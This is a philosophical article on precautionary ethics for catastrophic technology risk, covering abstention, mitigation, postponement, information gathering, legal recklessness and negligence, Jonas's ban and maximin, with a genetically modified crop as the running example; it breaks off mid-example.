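# Precautionary responses to catastrophic technology risk: abstaining, mitigating, postponing and gathering information

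## Risk, missing knowledge and the four responses

Precaution means acting against a danger before anyone has proved it is real. A government takes a precaution when it restricts a pesticide on early signs of harm, and so does a company when it holds back a product for more tests. The ethics of precaution deals with what people owe to others whom their activity might seriously harm, specifically whether they may go ahead and on how much evidence. Most of the literature grew out of environmental and biotechnology policy, and philosophers have since applied its ideas to climate change, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

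In *Precaution and Ethics*, a study for the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, Christian Munthe (2017) imagines a crop genetically modified to need none of the toxins and artificial fertilisers that farming now depends on, while still giving a rich enough harvest. Planting it would reduce serious current environmental damage. But in his example, according to current science, there are also sufficiently probable scenarios in which the crop later alters the ecosystem so much that people and many sentient animals suffer very serious harm.

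Farmers could plant the crop everywhere at once, but Munthe expects most people to find that preposterous, given the possible consequences. Or they could wait until researchers have shown that the crop is safe. But researchers can always refine the evidence further, so the wait could go on indefinitely while present farming continues to do damage. Munthe assumes most people would consider such a strong demand for precaution "moral lunacy". He cites no survey to support either judgement, and someone who fears ecological disaster enough might be willing to wait a very long time. Still, the case shows that leaving things as they are is not automatically the cautious option. The crop is itself a precaution against the harm present farming does, and the harm that continues during the wait is part of what Munthe calls the price of precaution.

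### What the decision-maker does not know

In ordinary speech a risk is any possible harm, but decision theorists use the word more narrowly. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how they distinguish risk from uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes of an action and can assign a probability to each. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

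All of these could apply to the crop. If farmers had already grown a hundred closely similar crops and five had gone wrong, ecologists could estimate the risk. If they could describe the danger (the crop crowds out wild plants, say) but could say only that it was "unlikely", they would face uncertainty. If the harm came by a route nobody had thought of, they would be ignorant of it, and their calculation would omit it however carefully they analysed the known scenarios.

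In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) uses the broader term "knowledge gap" for a lack of knowledge about facts that bear on which decision to make. Such gaps include imprecise figures, known areas of ignorance and areas of ignorance that nobody has noticed yet. Whether there is a gap depends partly on the decision-maker's standard. If ecologists are confident that a technology would cause between 100 and 200 deaths, there is a gap under a rule that requires an exact number, but not under one that requires only a range. Munthe argues that every real decision involves some gap, so the useful question is whether to tolerate it or to delay and try to narrow it. He also counts existential risks as knowledge gaps, because people usually have only a bare possibility or a vague likelihood of an extremely bad outcome, such as the end of humanity, rather than a precise probability.

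A catastrophe is a very severe harm to a great many people, or to a great many other beings whose welfare counts. Nobody has settled how severe the harm must be or how many it must affect. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), treats the possible effects of climate change as catastrophic because many millions could suffer severely. He does not call an effective carbon tax catastrophic, and expects it to cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that two easy cases do not make a test, and that Steel gives no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The objection is fair, and it applies to most writing on the subject.

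Irreversibility comes in degrees. Munthe asks how far people could undo an activity's effects, including unforeseen ones, and whether doing so would be practical. Reversal may be possible in principle but too expensive, because it needs years of monitoring and a team ready to intervene. It gets harder as the effects spread through complex natural systems, and inherited genetic changes spread without any further human action. A self-seeding crop is therefore worrying in a way that a badly designed tractor is not. Irreversibility is also distinct from catastrophe. The loss of one obscure beetle species is irreversible but hardly a catastrophe, whereas farming may recover within a year or two from a catastrophic harvest failure across a continent, even though the deaths it caused are permanent.

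### The precautionary principle

The best-known attempt to turn all this into a rule is the precautionary principle, which is really a family of principles that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved a danger. Its usual ancestor is the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental law in the 1970s; the federal government drew on the idea of precaution in 1976 when it defined environmental policy. As an example of the principle in statute, the Umweltbundesamt, in *Precautionary principle*, cites the Federal Immission Control Act. Under section 5 of that act, operators of plants that need a permit must take precautions against harmful environmental impacts. (The Umweltbundesamt is Germany's environment agency.)

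Asbestos is a standard example of why people wanted such a rule. Regulators disregarded the possible danger because scientists had not proved a causal link to lung disease, and by the time the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. From the 1980s, governments wrote the principle into international agreements. At the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro they adopted its most quoted form, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. States may still postpone a dangerous activity, which is often the protection that supporters of the principle want.

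The Rio wording is weak because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring action. In 1998, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference agreed on a stronger version. It says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causal links, and that the activity's proponent carries the burden of proof. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, states the strong idea more generally. If an activity may produce great harm, there is reason to prevent it unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious.

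Critics have attacked both versions with what Steel calls the dilemma objection. They argue that the weak principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong principle is incoherent, because precautions carry risks too. Munthe's crop illustrates the charge of incoherence. Anyone who must prevent every plausible serious environmental harm has to keep the crop out of the fields and also stop the farming it would replace. Steel points out that a minimum standard of evidence does not help, since the harm from the precaution may meet that standard as well. In the crop case it easily does, because present farming is already causing damage.

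His own answer starts by taking the principle apart. Any usable version has three adjustable parts:

- a knowledge condition, which fixes how much evidence of danger is enough;
- a harm condition, which fixes what kind of harm counts;
- a recommended precaution.

One of Steel's sample versions would ban any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then recommends switching to an alternative if that is feasible. The first would stop far more activities. Steel also requires consistency, meaning that a version cannot justify a precaution it also recommends against. The ban fails this test for the crop if present farming might also do irreversible damage. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers the less costly. The consistency test seems a good reply to the charge that every strong version contradicts itself,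 but it leaves a choice among many precautions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists postponing, banning and further study among those that can fill the third slot, and choosing between them requires some account of what each is for.

### Two duties and four responses

Munthe derives that account from two duties that underlie any precautionary rule. People should not expose others to risk unless this is necessary for sufficiently important benefits. Anyone making a decision that may expose others to risk should also have sufficiently good information about the risks and benefits. He compares imposing an unjustified risk to recklessness in law, and deciding for others on too little information to negligence, though lawyers define both faults more exactly.

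Someone can commit either fault without the other. A company that knows every relevant probability and sells a gravely dangerous crop for a trivial profit is reckless but not negligent. A company that plants a crop without testing it is negligent even if the crop turns out to be harmless and the evidence it failed to collect would have shown the gamble to be a good one. The duty not to be reckless also requires that a risk be necessary for the benefit. If another crop offers the same benefit with less danger, the benefit no longer justifies taking the larger risk.

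There are two ways to avoid recklessness. Abstention means not undertaking the activity, with no plan to take it up later. Mitigation means going ahead with measures that lower the probability or the size of the harm. For instance, breeders could make the new crop sterile, a common barrier in biotechnology that keeps a plant from spreading by itself. Munthe notes that farmers can then no longer grow next year's seed along with this year's harvest, so only those who can afford to buy seed every year go on using the crop.

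To avoid negligence, a decision-maker can postpone or gather information. Postponing means putting off the decision whether to undertake the activity. Gathering information means doing research or testing to improve the evidence the decision will be based on, such as growing the crop next to wild plants in a sealed greenhouse.

Abstaining and postponing both mean that nobody plants the crop, but postponing leaves the question open. Regulators abstain by imposing a ban with no time limit and postpone by imposing a moratorium, which is a temporary ban. Munthe thinks a moratorium is typically the right measure for a class of technologies with drastic knowledge gaps. A permanent ban suits technologies that people already know to be very dangerous and that offer little or nothing in return. Such a ban is permanent only in the sense that no one has planned a review, since new knowledge may still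 give a reason to reconsider it.

Mitigation and information gathering can also be hard to tell apart, because a field trial usually involves both. The trial produces evidence, and the fence around it mitigates the risk that the trial itself poses to people.

Postponing a decision prevents an ill-informed choice only while the delay lasts, and it adds no evidence by itself. A regulator who waits five years without funding research will face the same gap in knowledge unless somebody else has filled it. The usual proposal is therefore a moratorium with a research programme, which combines postponement with information gathering. Munthe adds that the moratorium must exempt whatever uses of the technology the research needs, or it will block evidence that could allow it to end. He allows that a plain ban may have to replace the moratorium if even basic research would be too dangerous.

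Other combinations let the activity begin. A regulator can license the crop for a few years, require barriers and monitoring, and then reassess. This combines mitigation with information gathering without postponing the benefits. It works for harms that show up early and that people can still undo. Monitoring comes too late if the first sign of trouble is irreversible damage.

### A numerical example

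Suppose that a new technology is worth +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is harmful, and that the harm is irreversible. It is already one or the other, but nobody knows which. The probability that it is harmful is 5%. The units are arbitrary and stand for whatever matters in the decision. To get the expected value of using the technology now, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

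0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45

Abstaining is worth 0, so a decision-maker who goes by expected value alone will use the technology, though the margin is not large. With a probability of harm *p*, the expected value is 100 − 1,100*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is 1/11, or about 9.1%. If there is a knowledge gap instead of a known probability, and experts can say only that *p* is between 1% and 20%, the expected value is between −120 and 89, and the decision-maker can no longer choose by expected value alone.

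These figures leave out some of what makes real cases hard. They give abstention a value of zero, but in the crop case it would be negative because the damage from present farming would continue. They also give a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit, which many people reject. Finally, they leave out who benefits and who is harmed. Munthe mentions herbicide-tolerant crops whose benefit may be mostly a modest profit for the seller, while risks such as resistant weeds fall on a much wider group. The result would still be 45 if the +100 went to one company and the −1,000 fell on everybody else.

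Using the technology now and abstaining from it are only two of the options. Mitigation would lower the 5% chance of harm or shrink the loss of 1,000, but would probably also reduce the benefit of 100. Postponement would delay the benefit and, for the time being, expose nobody to the loss. A good enough test might show whether the technology is harmful before anybody uses it.

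## Reckless and negligent risk-taking

Munthe borrows the words "reckless" and "negligent" from the law, where they help to decide whether someone has committed a crime or owes damages. Lawyers mostly distinguish the two by whether the person was aware of the risk, while Munthe distinguishes them by which duty the person failed in. In his view, a reckless person imposes a risk that the benefits do not justify, and a negligent person decides on too little information. The two methods usually give the same verdict, but they differ for someone who knows that she does not know how dangerous her activity is. People who introduce new technologies are often in that position.

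### The legal tests

The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have drawn on since the 1960s, defines both recklessness and negligence. A person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause the harm, or that some fact which makes the conduct criminal exists. His disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, given what he was doing, why he was doing it and what he knew of the circumstances. A person acts negligently if he "should be aware" of such a risk but fails to perceive it, and the failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in his situation.

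Both definitions concern the same kind of risk, but they differ in whether the person is aware of it. A farmer who burns stubble beside a village on a windy day is reckless if he sees that the fire may reach the houses and lights it anyway, and negligent if he never thinks of the danger but any reasonable farmer would. The Code treats recklessness as the more serious fault. When a criminal statute names no state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only where the legislature has said so.

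The word "substantial" could exclude catastrophic risks, which are often improbable. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two American theorists of criminal law, argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that it is not a separate requirement from "unjustifiable". This seems right. Somebody who takes a one-in-10,000 chance of poisoning a city's water for a prank has no justification, while a surgeon may take a one-in-three chance of killing a consenting patient who would otherwise die. English law has left the matter open. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness*, an Australian report, English courts sometimes speak of a "significant", "obvious" or "likely" risk, and at other times of a merely "possible" one.

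English judges have also changed their minds about whether a reckless person must be aware of the risk. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), the court held that the accused must have foreseen that the particular kind of harm might happen and gone on to take the risk. The House of Lords dropped that requirement in *Caldwell* (1981). Under Lord Diplock's direction in that case, as set out in *Recklessness* (Crosby, 2008), a person was reckless if his act created an obvious risk of damage to property and he either gave no thought to the possibility or recognised some risk and went on. The risk had to be obvious to an ordinary prudent person, whoever the defendant was.

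The Lords abandoned this test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers in the yard behind a shop, thrown them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised it might spread, but the judge told the jury to apply the standard of a reasonable man and make no allowance for age, and the jury convicted. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords held that someone who genuinely does not perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but does not deserve a conviction for a serious crime because of it. They made an exception for people who fail to perceive a risk because they have got themselves drunk. In cases of criminal damage, a person is now reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the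 circumstances he knows of.

Tort law, which governs who pays for an injury, distinguishes recklessness from negligence less sharply. Rapp, in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, complains that American courts have never interpreted its definition of recklessness consistently. The American Law Institute's *Torts*, the current Third Restatement, replaces the comparable provisions of the Second. Section 2 sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in his situation, and the burden of a precaution must be so slight compared with the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. A person can therefore be reckless in American tort law without noticing the danger, much as he could under *Caldwell*. Under section 3, a person is negligent if he does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances, which depends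 mainly on how likely and severe the foreseeable harm is and how burdensome it would be to prevent.

Judge Learned Hand put the balance between burden and risk into algebra. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore and a tug was moving boats nearby. It sank with its cargo of flour. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the loss *L* if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution for which

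*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand thought it fair to expect a man on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

The technology that has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and otherwise brings a benefit of 100, has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The Hand formula therefore requires a barrier that removes the danger completely if it costs 30, but not if it costs 60. A barrier that only halves the chance of harm prevents an expected loss of 25, so it is not required at a cost of 30. Economists of law now use the formula this way, comparing the burden of each precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test was somewhat different. The formula can also cover abstention, whose burden is the expected benefit given up. Here that is 0.95 × 100 = 95, which is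 more than 50, so abstention is not required.

All of this assumes that *P* is known. If experts can say only that the probability is between 1% and 20%, the expected loss is anywhere from 10 to 200, and the complete barrier at 30 is required only if the probability is above 3%. A court can ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen and whether reasonable care included finding out more, but it then needs a standard for how much inquiry is reasonable. Somewhat oddly, the best-known legal formula for negligence measures whether a risk is worth its benefits, which in Munthe's vocabulary is a question about recklessness.

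### Four people who sell the crop

Four people each run a seed company that is about to sell a new crop. As before, the crop is worth +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is harmful.

Agnes estimates from her own trials that the probability of harm is 20%, so the expected value of selling is 80 − 200 = −120. She knows the odds are bad but sells anyway because most of the loss would fall on other people. She is reckless both in law and in Munthe's sense. Further trials would not help her unless she had reason to doubt the existing ones.

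Boris never considers that the crop might spread, though any sensible person in his trade would. Under the *Model Penal Code* he is negligent if his failure is bad enough. Before 2003 an English court could have called him reckless if the crop endangered property, because the risk was obvious and he gave it no thought. Some lawyers have wanted a separate name for his state of mind, "heedlessness", but *The unresolved problem of recklessness* dismisses this as the *Caldwell* test under a new name. On Munthe's account he is negligent and may also be reckless. If easily available studies put the probability of harm at 20%, Boris unknowingly imposes the same bad gamble as Agnes.

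Clara's scientists can tell her only that the probability of harm is between 1% and 20%. They propose a year of greenhouse trials, which would probably narrow the range, but she sells the crop at once. She is aware of a serious danger and disregards it, so she is legally reckless if a court finds the risk substantial and unjustifiable. The law uses "risk" in its ordinary sense, so she can still be reckless even though nobody can put a probability on the harm. In Munthe's sense, however, she is negligent, because she gambles on other people's behalf without finding out whether the gamble is good or terrible (its expected value is somewhere between −120 and 89).

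David investigates the risk carefully but gets it wrong. He pays for good trials and has outsiders check them. The estimated probability of harm is 1%, which makes the expected value 89, and he sells the crop. It then destroys the neighbours' land in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. David is neither reckless nor negligent on either account. Some activities, however, carry strict liability, under which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they are not at fault.

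| | In law | In Munthe's sense | What would have avoided the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes knows the odds are bad | Reckless | Reckless | Abstaining or mitigating |
| Boris never asks | Negligent | Negligent, perhaps also reckless | Gathering information |
| Clara knows that she does not know | Reckless | Negligent | Postponing and gathering information |
| David inquires and errs | No fault | No fault | Nothing |

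The old English test dealt awkwardly with David, because Lord Diplock's direction, read literally, covered anyone who recognised a risk, however small, and went ahead. But it seemed not to cover someone who considered the matter and wrongly decided that there was no risk. Crosby notes that no defendant ever succeeded by arguing this. One man was at first acquitted because he thought he had eliminated the risk, but the appeal court read his evidence as meaning that he had eliminated as much of it as possible, and so knew that some was left. This distinction matters to anyone who relies on mitigation. A company that builds a barrier has to decide whether it is still imposing a risk, and having taken precautions does not settle that question. Since *R v G*, David's awareness of a small risk does not make him reckless, because it was reasonable to take that risk.

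Clara's case shows that the legal verdict doesn't determine the right response. Munthe pairs recklessness with abstaining and mitigating. If Clara applied this pairing because a court would call her reckless, she might give up a crop that is probably worth having. She lacks evidence, so her first remedy is to wait and run the trials. Anyone who uses the pairing should therefore use "reckless" and "negligent" in Munthe's sense.

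Even in that sense, the pairing is only approximate. Suppose that a barrier would cut Clara's possible loss from 1,000 to 100 at no great cost. At a 20% probability of harm, the expected value would then be 80 − 20 = 60, and at 1% it would be 98. Selling would be a good gamble at either end of the range, so she would no longer need the trials to decide. Mitigation can thus remove negligence by making the missing information less important. Abstaining is less certain to remove it, because if the crop would replace harmful farming, giving it up without investigation is also an ill-informed decision that affects others.

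It also matters that Clara could reasonably have obtained better evidence. A doctor who gives a dying patient a poorly tested drug knows about as little as Clara does, but the doctor is neither reckless nor negligent if the patient will die before the trial results are available.

### Choosing not to know

W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician and philosopher, described a man who starts out like Clara and talks himself into feeling like David. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), a shipowner is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. He knows the ship is old, badly built and often in need of repair, and he thinks he ought to have it overhauled, which would be expensive. He overcomes his doubts by telling himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He watches it leave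 without worry, and collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean. Clifford grants that the owner sincerely believed in his ship, but finds him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

The shipowner is negligent in Munthe's terms, because he could have paid for an inspection. His legal position depends on which moment the court considers. On the day of sailing he is aware of no risk, which suggests negligence at most. But he was aware of it earlier, while he was still arguing himself out of his doubts, and it was then that he decided not to have the ship overhauled. Under *R v Stephenson*, an English judgment of 1979, he seems to be reckless. Crosby reports that Lord Lane required a defendant to have been aware of the risk at some point, but held that putting it out of his mind does not excuse him. Without such a rule, people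 who are good at deceiving themselves would have a defence that honest people lack.

Wilful blindness is a more calculating way of staying ignorant, in which a person suspects the truth and makes sure that he never confirms it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but said he did not know what was in it, and the appeal court upheld his conviction for knowingly bringing in the drug. Under the *Model Penal Code*, such a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court also required that the person have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact.

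Clifford's shipowner would probably escape this doctrine, because he came to believe that the ship was sound. So would a company that cancels a safety study because it fears the study might reveal a 5% chance of disaster, since 5% is not a high probability. But the doctrine matters mainly for crimes that require knowledge. For recklessness, it is enough that the company is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and cancelling the study is evidence that it was. Clara is unwilling to wait for an answer, but she has cancelled nothing and is not trying to avoid one. That may make her less blameworthy than the company, but it does not reduce the danger to her customers' neighbours.

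### Whether ignorance can be blameworthy

Boris and the shipowner present the same difficulty, because neither sees anything wrong with what he is doing by the time he acts. Holly Smith examined such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her main example, a doctor gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen to help it breathe, and the oxygen damages the baby's eyes. A recent issue of his medical journal had described the danger, but he had not read it. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act" because it leaves the agent ignorant of the danger, and she asks whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading.

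One argument for blaming the doctor only for his neglect appeals to his motives. On the account of blame Smith uses, a person deserves blame for a wrong act if it springs from an objectionable set of desires and aversions, such as a love of leisure that outweighs his concern for patients. Such motives may explain why the doctor didn't open the journal, but when he treated the baby he was trying to save it, and he chose well given what he believed. Against this, one can say that the risk of such injuries is what makes it wrong to neglect medical journals, and that a drunk driver who can't brake in time gets no credit for trying.

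On both views, the fault occurs while the person could still find out about the risk. For decisions about technology, this agreement probably matters more than the choice between the views. A regulator should therefore examine how a company decided which tests to run in the months before the sale, and not only whether it believed its product was safe on the day itself.

In *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan argue that inadvertent negligence is not culpable at all, because culpability requires choosing to impose a risk that one is aware of. At any moment, a person is failing to notice many things, has forgotten others, and is mistaken about still more. Nobody could obey an instruction to notice everything that affects other people's safety, however much they cared about it. In one of their cases, parents leave a small child in the bath while they greet their guests. They forget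 about the child, who drowns. The parents never chose to endanger the child. They would have gone back at once if they had remembered, but a person cannot simply decide to remember.

Alexander and Ferzan also think it doesn't help to ask what a reasonable person would have noticed. A reasonable person with all the defendant's beliefs would do what the defendant did, while one who knew every relevant fact would never make a mistake, which would make everyone who causes an accident negligent. They think any choice between these extremes is arbitrary. They do allow blame for an earlier conscious choice. On their view, Smith's doctor was reckless when he put the journal down if he thought, "My patients may suffer if I don't read this", but he was not culpable at any point if he merely forgot about it.

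The best-known reply is H. L. A. Hart's 1961 essay defending punishment for negligence. Hart thought punishment could be justified if a person had the normal capacity to think about the danger and a fair opportunity to use it. Saying "I just didn't think" does not show that the person was unable to think. Alexander and Ferzan answer that a general capacity is not enough. The parents are able to remember a child in a bath, but nothing prompted them to at the crucial moment, and given the thoughts they had, it is hard to say what they should have done differently.

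Crosby tries to separate the cases by asking why the person gave the risk no thought. If he was in a rage, or did not much care what happened to other people, he has shown too little practical concern for them and deserves blame. He is not to blame if he was incapable of foreseeing the danger. This would excuse children who are too young to foresee how a fire may spread, but not a callous adult. The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith had already objected to such lists. He asked why absent-mindedness caused by worry should not count in a person's favour if excitement or exhaustion can. Crosby's appeal to concern for others gives a partial answer, but it does not cover the parents in the example, who were devoted to their child.

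Alexander and Ferzan seem to be right about those parents. Their argument is much weaker for a company that introduces a dangerous technology, because it depends on what one person happens to notice at a given moment. A company has months, staff and a budget. It can write checklists and hire people to look for trouble instead of relying on anyone's memory, and it consciously chooses whether to do so. The charge of arbitrariness is also somewhat weaker. In pharmaceuticals, as Munthe points out, regulators already require scientific research to support a company's claims about a drug's benefits and risks. It is not arbitrary to say that a reasonable drug company would have known what such research would have revealed.

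Excusing a person does not make their decision a good one. If Boris's mistake was innocent, he may deserve no punishment, but he still decided for his neighbours with too little information. They could have objected beforehand, and a regulator could have stopped him.

### Risks that never lead to harm

There is an 80% chance that Agnes's crop is safe. If it is, nobody loses anything, and it is fair to ask whether she has wronged anyone. Clifford was sure that his shipowner would have been no less guilty, only "not found out", if the ship had made that voyage and many more safely. Alexander and Ferzan likewise hold that luck makes no difference to culpability, since the person made the same choice either way.

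The law punishes some reckless conduct that harms nobody, but liability often still depends on harm. Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that places, or may place, another person in danger of death or serious injury. This offence, reckless endangerment, does not require anyone to be harmed. Anyone who knowingly points a firearm at another person is presumed to be reckless and to create danger, whether or not he believed that it was loaded. But if somebody dies, the same reckless conduct can be manslaughter, which is a felony. In tort, a claimant must usually show an injury. For example, the owner of the barge *Anna C* would have lost nothing by leaving her unattended if she had stayed at her moorings.

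Philosophers disagree about what the people at risk have lost. Claire Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), argues that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, even if it never leads to an injury. But Agnes's crop was already either safe or harmful when she sold it. If it was safe, her neighbours were in no danger, and the 20% described only the state of the evidence. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues instead that imposing a risk on people reduces their freedom by closing off some of their safe options, as a trap hidden in a field makes it unsafe to walk there even for people who never step on it. But a crop that was safe all along closes off no safe options, so this account has a similar problem. Munthe objects more broadly in his encyclopedia entry that theories based on rights or justice have to assume, without giving a reason, that exposure to risk is equivalent to harm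 or loss.

It may be better not to look for a hidden injury. A rule about what people may do has to depend on what they can know when they act, because nobody can follow a rule that depends on how things turn out. Agnes broke a sensible rule of that kind, and her neighbours can complain, whether or not they lost anything, that she risked their land in a way she could not justify to them.

Boris is a harder case if the crop was safe and the evidence he never collected would have supported selling it. Munthe distinguishes several accounts of what is wrong with deciding on information one could have improved. Steel treats the fault as instrumental, in that better information matters because it leads to better decisions. On that view it is hard to say what was wrong with this particular sale, although never checking is plainly a bad habit. Munthe has treated having better information as a moral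 consideration in its own right, so that Boris did something wrong even though an inquiry would have changed nothing. Steel's view seems easier to defend for a single decision. The difference is small for public policy, because regulators have to set a rule for every company before anyone knows which will be lucky.

The case for acting on a risk before any harm occurs is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic. No company could compensate a continent for a ruined food supply, and if the harm is large enough there may be nobody left to sue. The threat of damages then does little to deter anyone, so the law has to intervene earlier, through offences such as reckless endangerment or through licences and required tests.

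Tests of individual fault also work badly when many people create a risk together. If 10,000 growers each add a one-in-50,000 chance of ecological disaster, the combined chance is about 18%, but a prosecutor could hardly show that any one of them took a substantial risk. Munthe observes that most environmental risks arise this way. He argues that to prevent them, governments will almost always have to treat individuals more forcefully than their small contributions alone would justify.

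## Abstaining from a technology or making it safer

Agnes, who knows that her crop is a bad gamble for her neighbours, can give it up permanently or make it safer. Making it safer seems better because it keeps part of the benefit, though some philosophers have argued that certain dangers are so great that people must abstain even when disaster is unlikely.

### Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity

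Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, went furthest. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which came out in German in 1979, he held that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole" on an action. The word "essence" extends the rule to technologies that would leave people alive but without dignity. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, traces how Jonas got there. In outline, the argument runs:

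1. Humanity ought to continue. Jonas believed that nature has purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that human beings, as the freest product of evolution, have a duty to preserve life.
2. Modern technology is now powerful enough to destroy humanity or disfigure it.
3. People cannot foresee the long-term effects of this power, and research will never remove the uncertainty.
4. When forecasts disagree and this much is at stake, people should listen to those that warn of catastrophe.

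Jonas concluded that the mere possibility of such a catastrophe is enough to forbid the gamble. As Guillaume points out, this absolute obligation differs from the precautionary principle, whose supporters expect to adjust their measures as the science improves. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas argued that traditional ethics has no precedent for actions of this kind. He also proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people picture distant disasters vividly enough to be frightened by them, because a dry forecast may not move anyone to act.

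*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, raises several objections to the claim that humanity ought to continue. One is that people who do not exist yet have no rights, so it is unclear how anyone can owe them a future. Jonas answered that parents have duties to a child who can do nothing for them in return, and he took this as the model for all responsibility. Another is that our descendants might be content without the dignity we had failed to preserve. He replied that their failure to protest would be the gravest charge against us. His view of nature is a more serious problem. Guillaume thinks Jonas needed a rational metaphysics and never quite established one, and *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on this argument, finds it untenable as it stands but partly repairable. This may not matter much for the ban, since someone can reject Jonas's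 biology and still think human extinction would be about as bad as anything could be.

A worse problem with the ban, and with the strongest versions of the precautionary principle, is that every option carries some chance of the forbidden outcome. The ban rules out both Munthe's crop and present farming, since either might lead to a fatal collapse of the food supply. Munthe concludes that it prevents any sensible comparison between them. Accepting mere possibilities makes this worse, because an inventive person can describe how almost anything might lead to extinction. Munthe remarks elsewhere that people imagine many catastrophe scenarios and still miss credible ones.

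A defender could limit the ban to gambles taken to improve human life. This has some basis in Jonas, who, according to the Claremont Review of Books, opposed the belief that people must improve the human lot at all costs. If present farming were about to ruin the food supply, planting the crop would be a rescue and the ban would not apply. But a new painkiller is an improvement, and somebody could invent a far-fetched story in which it ends humanity. To allow the painkiller, the defender has to say that the chance is too small to matter, and so has to consider probability after all. Munthe seems right that people cannot avoid such risks altogether and can only choose less serious ones over more serious ones. A very strict rule is still possible, under which even a small credible chance of extinction outweighs a large benefit.

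### Maximin

Maximin is the decision theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The argument for it assumes a decision-maker who can list and rank the possible outcomes but has no usable probabilities. She cannot say that a good outcome is likely enough to make up for a bad one, but she knows that an option will turn out no worse than its worst outcome. If she should want security in these circumstances, she should choose the option with the best guaranteed minimum.

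For the technology worth +100 if safe and −1,000 if harmful, the worst outcome of using it is −1,000 and the worst outcome of abstaining is 0. Abstaining is therefore the maximin choice. It would still be the maximin choice if the benefit were a million and the chance of harm one in a billion, which is hard to accept.

The same difficulty arises in much less dramatic cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another with an option that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the first scenario had a probability of 99%, the expected values would be 6.99 and 14.90. Supporters reply that nobody should use maximin when such probabilities are available. Even without them, the choice looks timid unless there is an important threshold between 5 and 6. Maximin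 is a good rule if, for example, a family can live on 6 but starves on 5.

Maximin is also a problem when every option could end in the worst outcome. If present farming might cause the same −1,000 as the new crop, the two options tie, even if the disaster is a hundred times more likely under one of them. Comparing the second-worst outcomes may break the tie, but it still doesn't take into account how likely the disaster is.

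Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, devised a case in which it isn't obvious what caution requires. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Its managers can add iron acetate, which will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die either way. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

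| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

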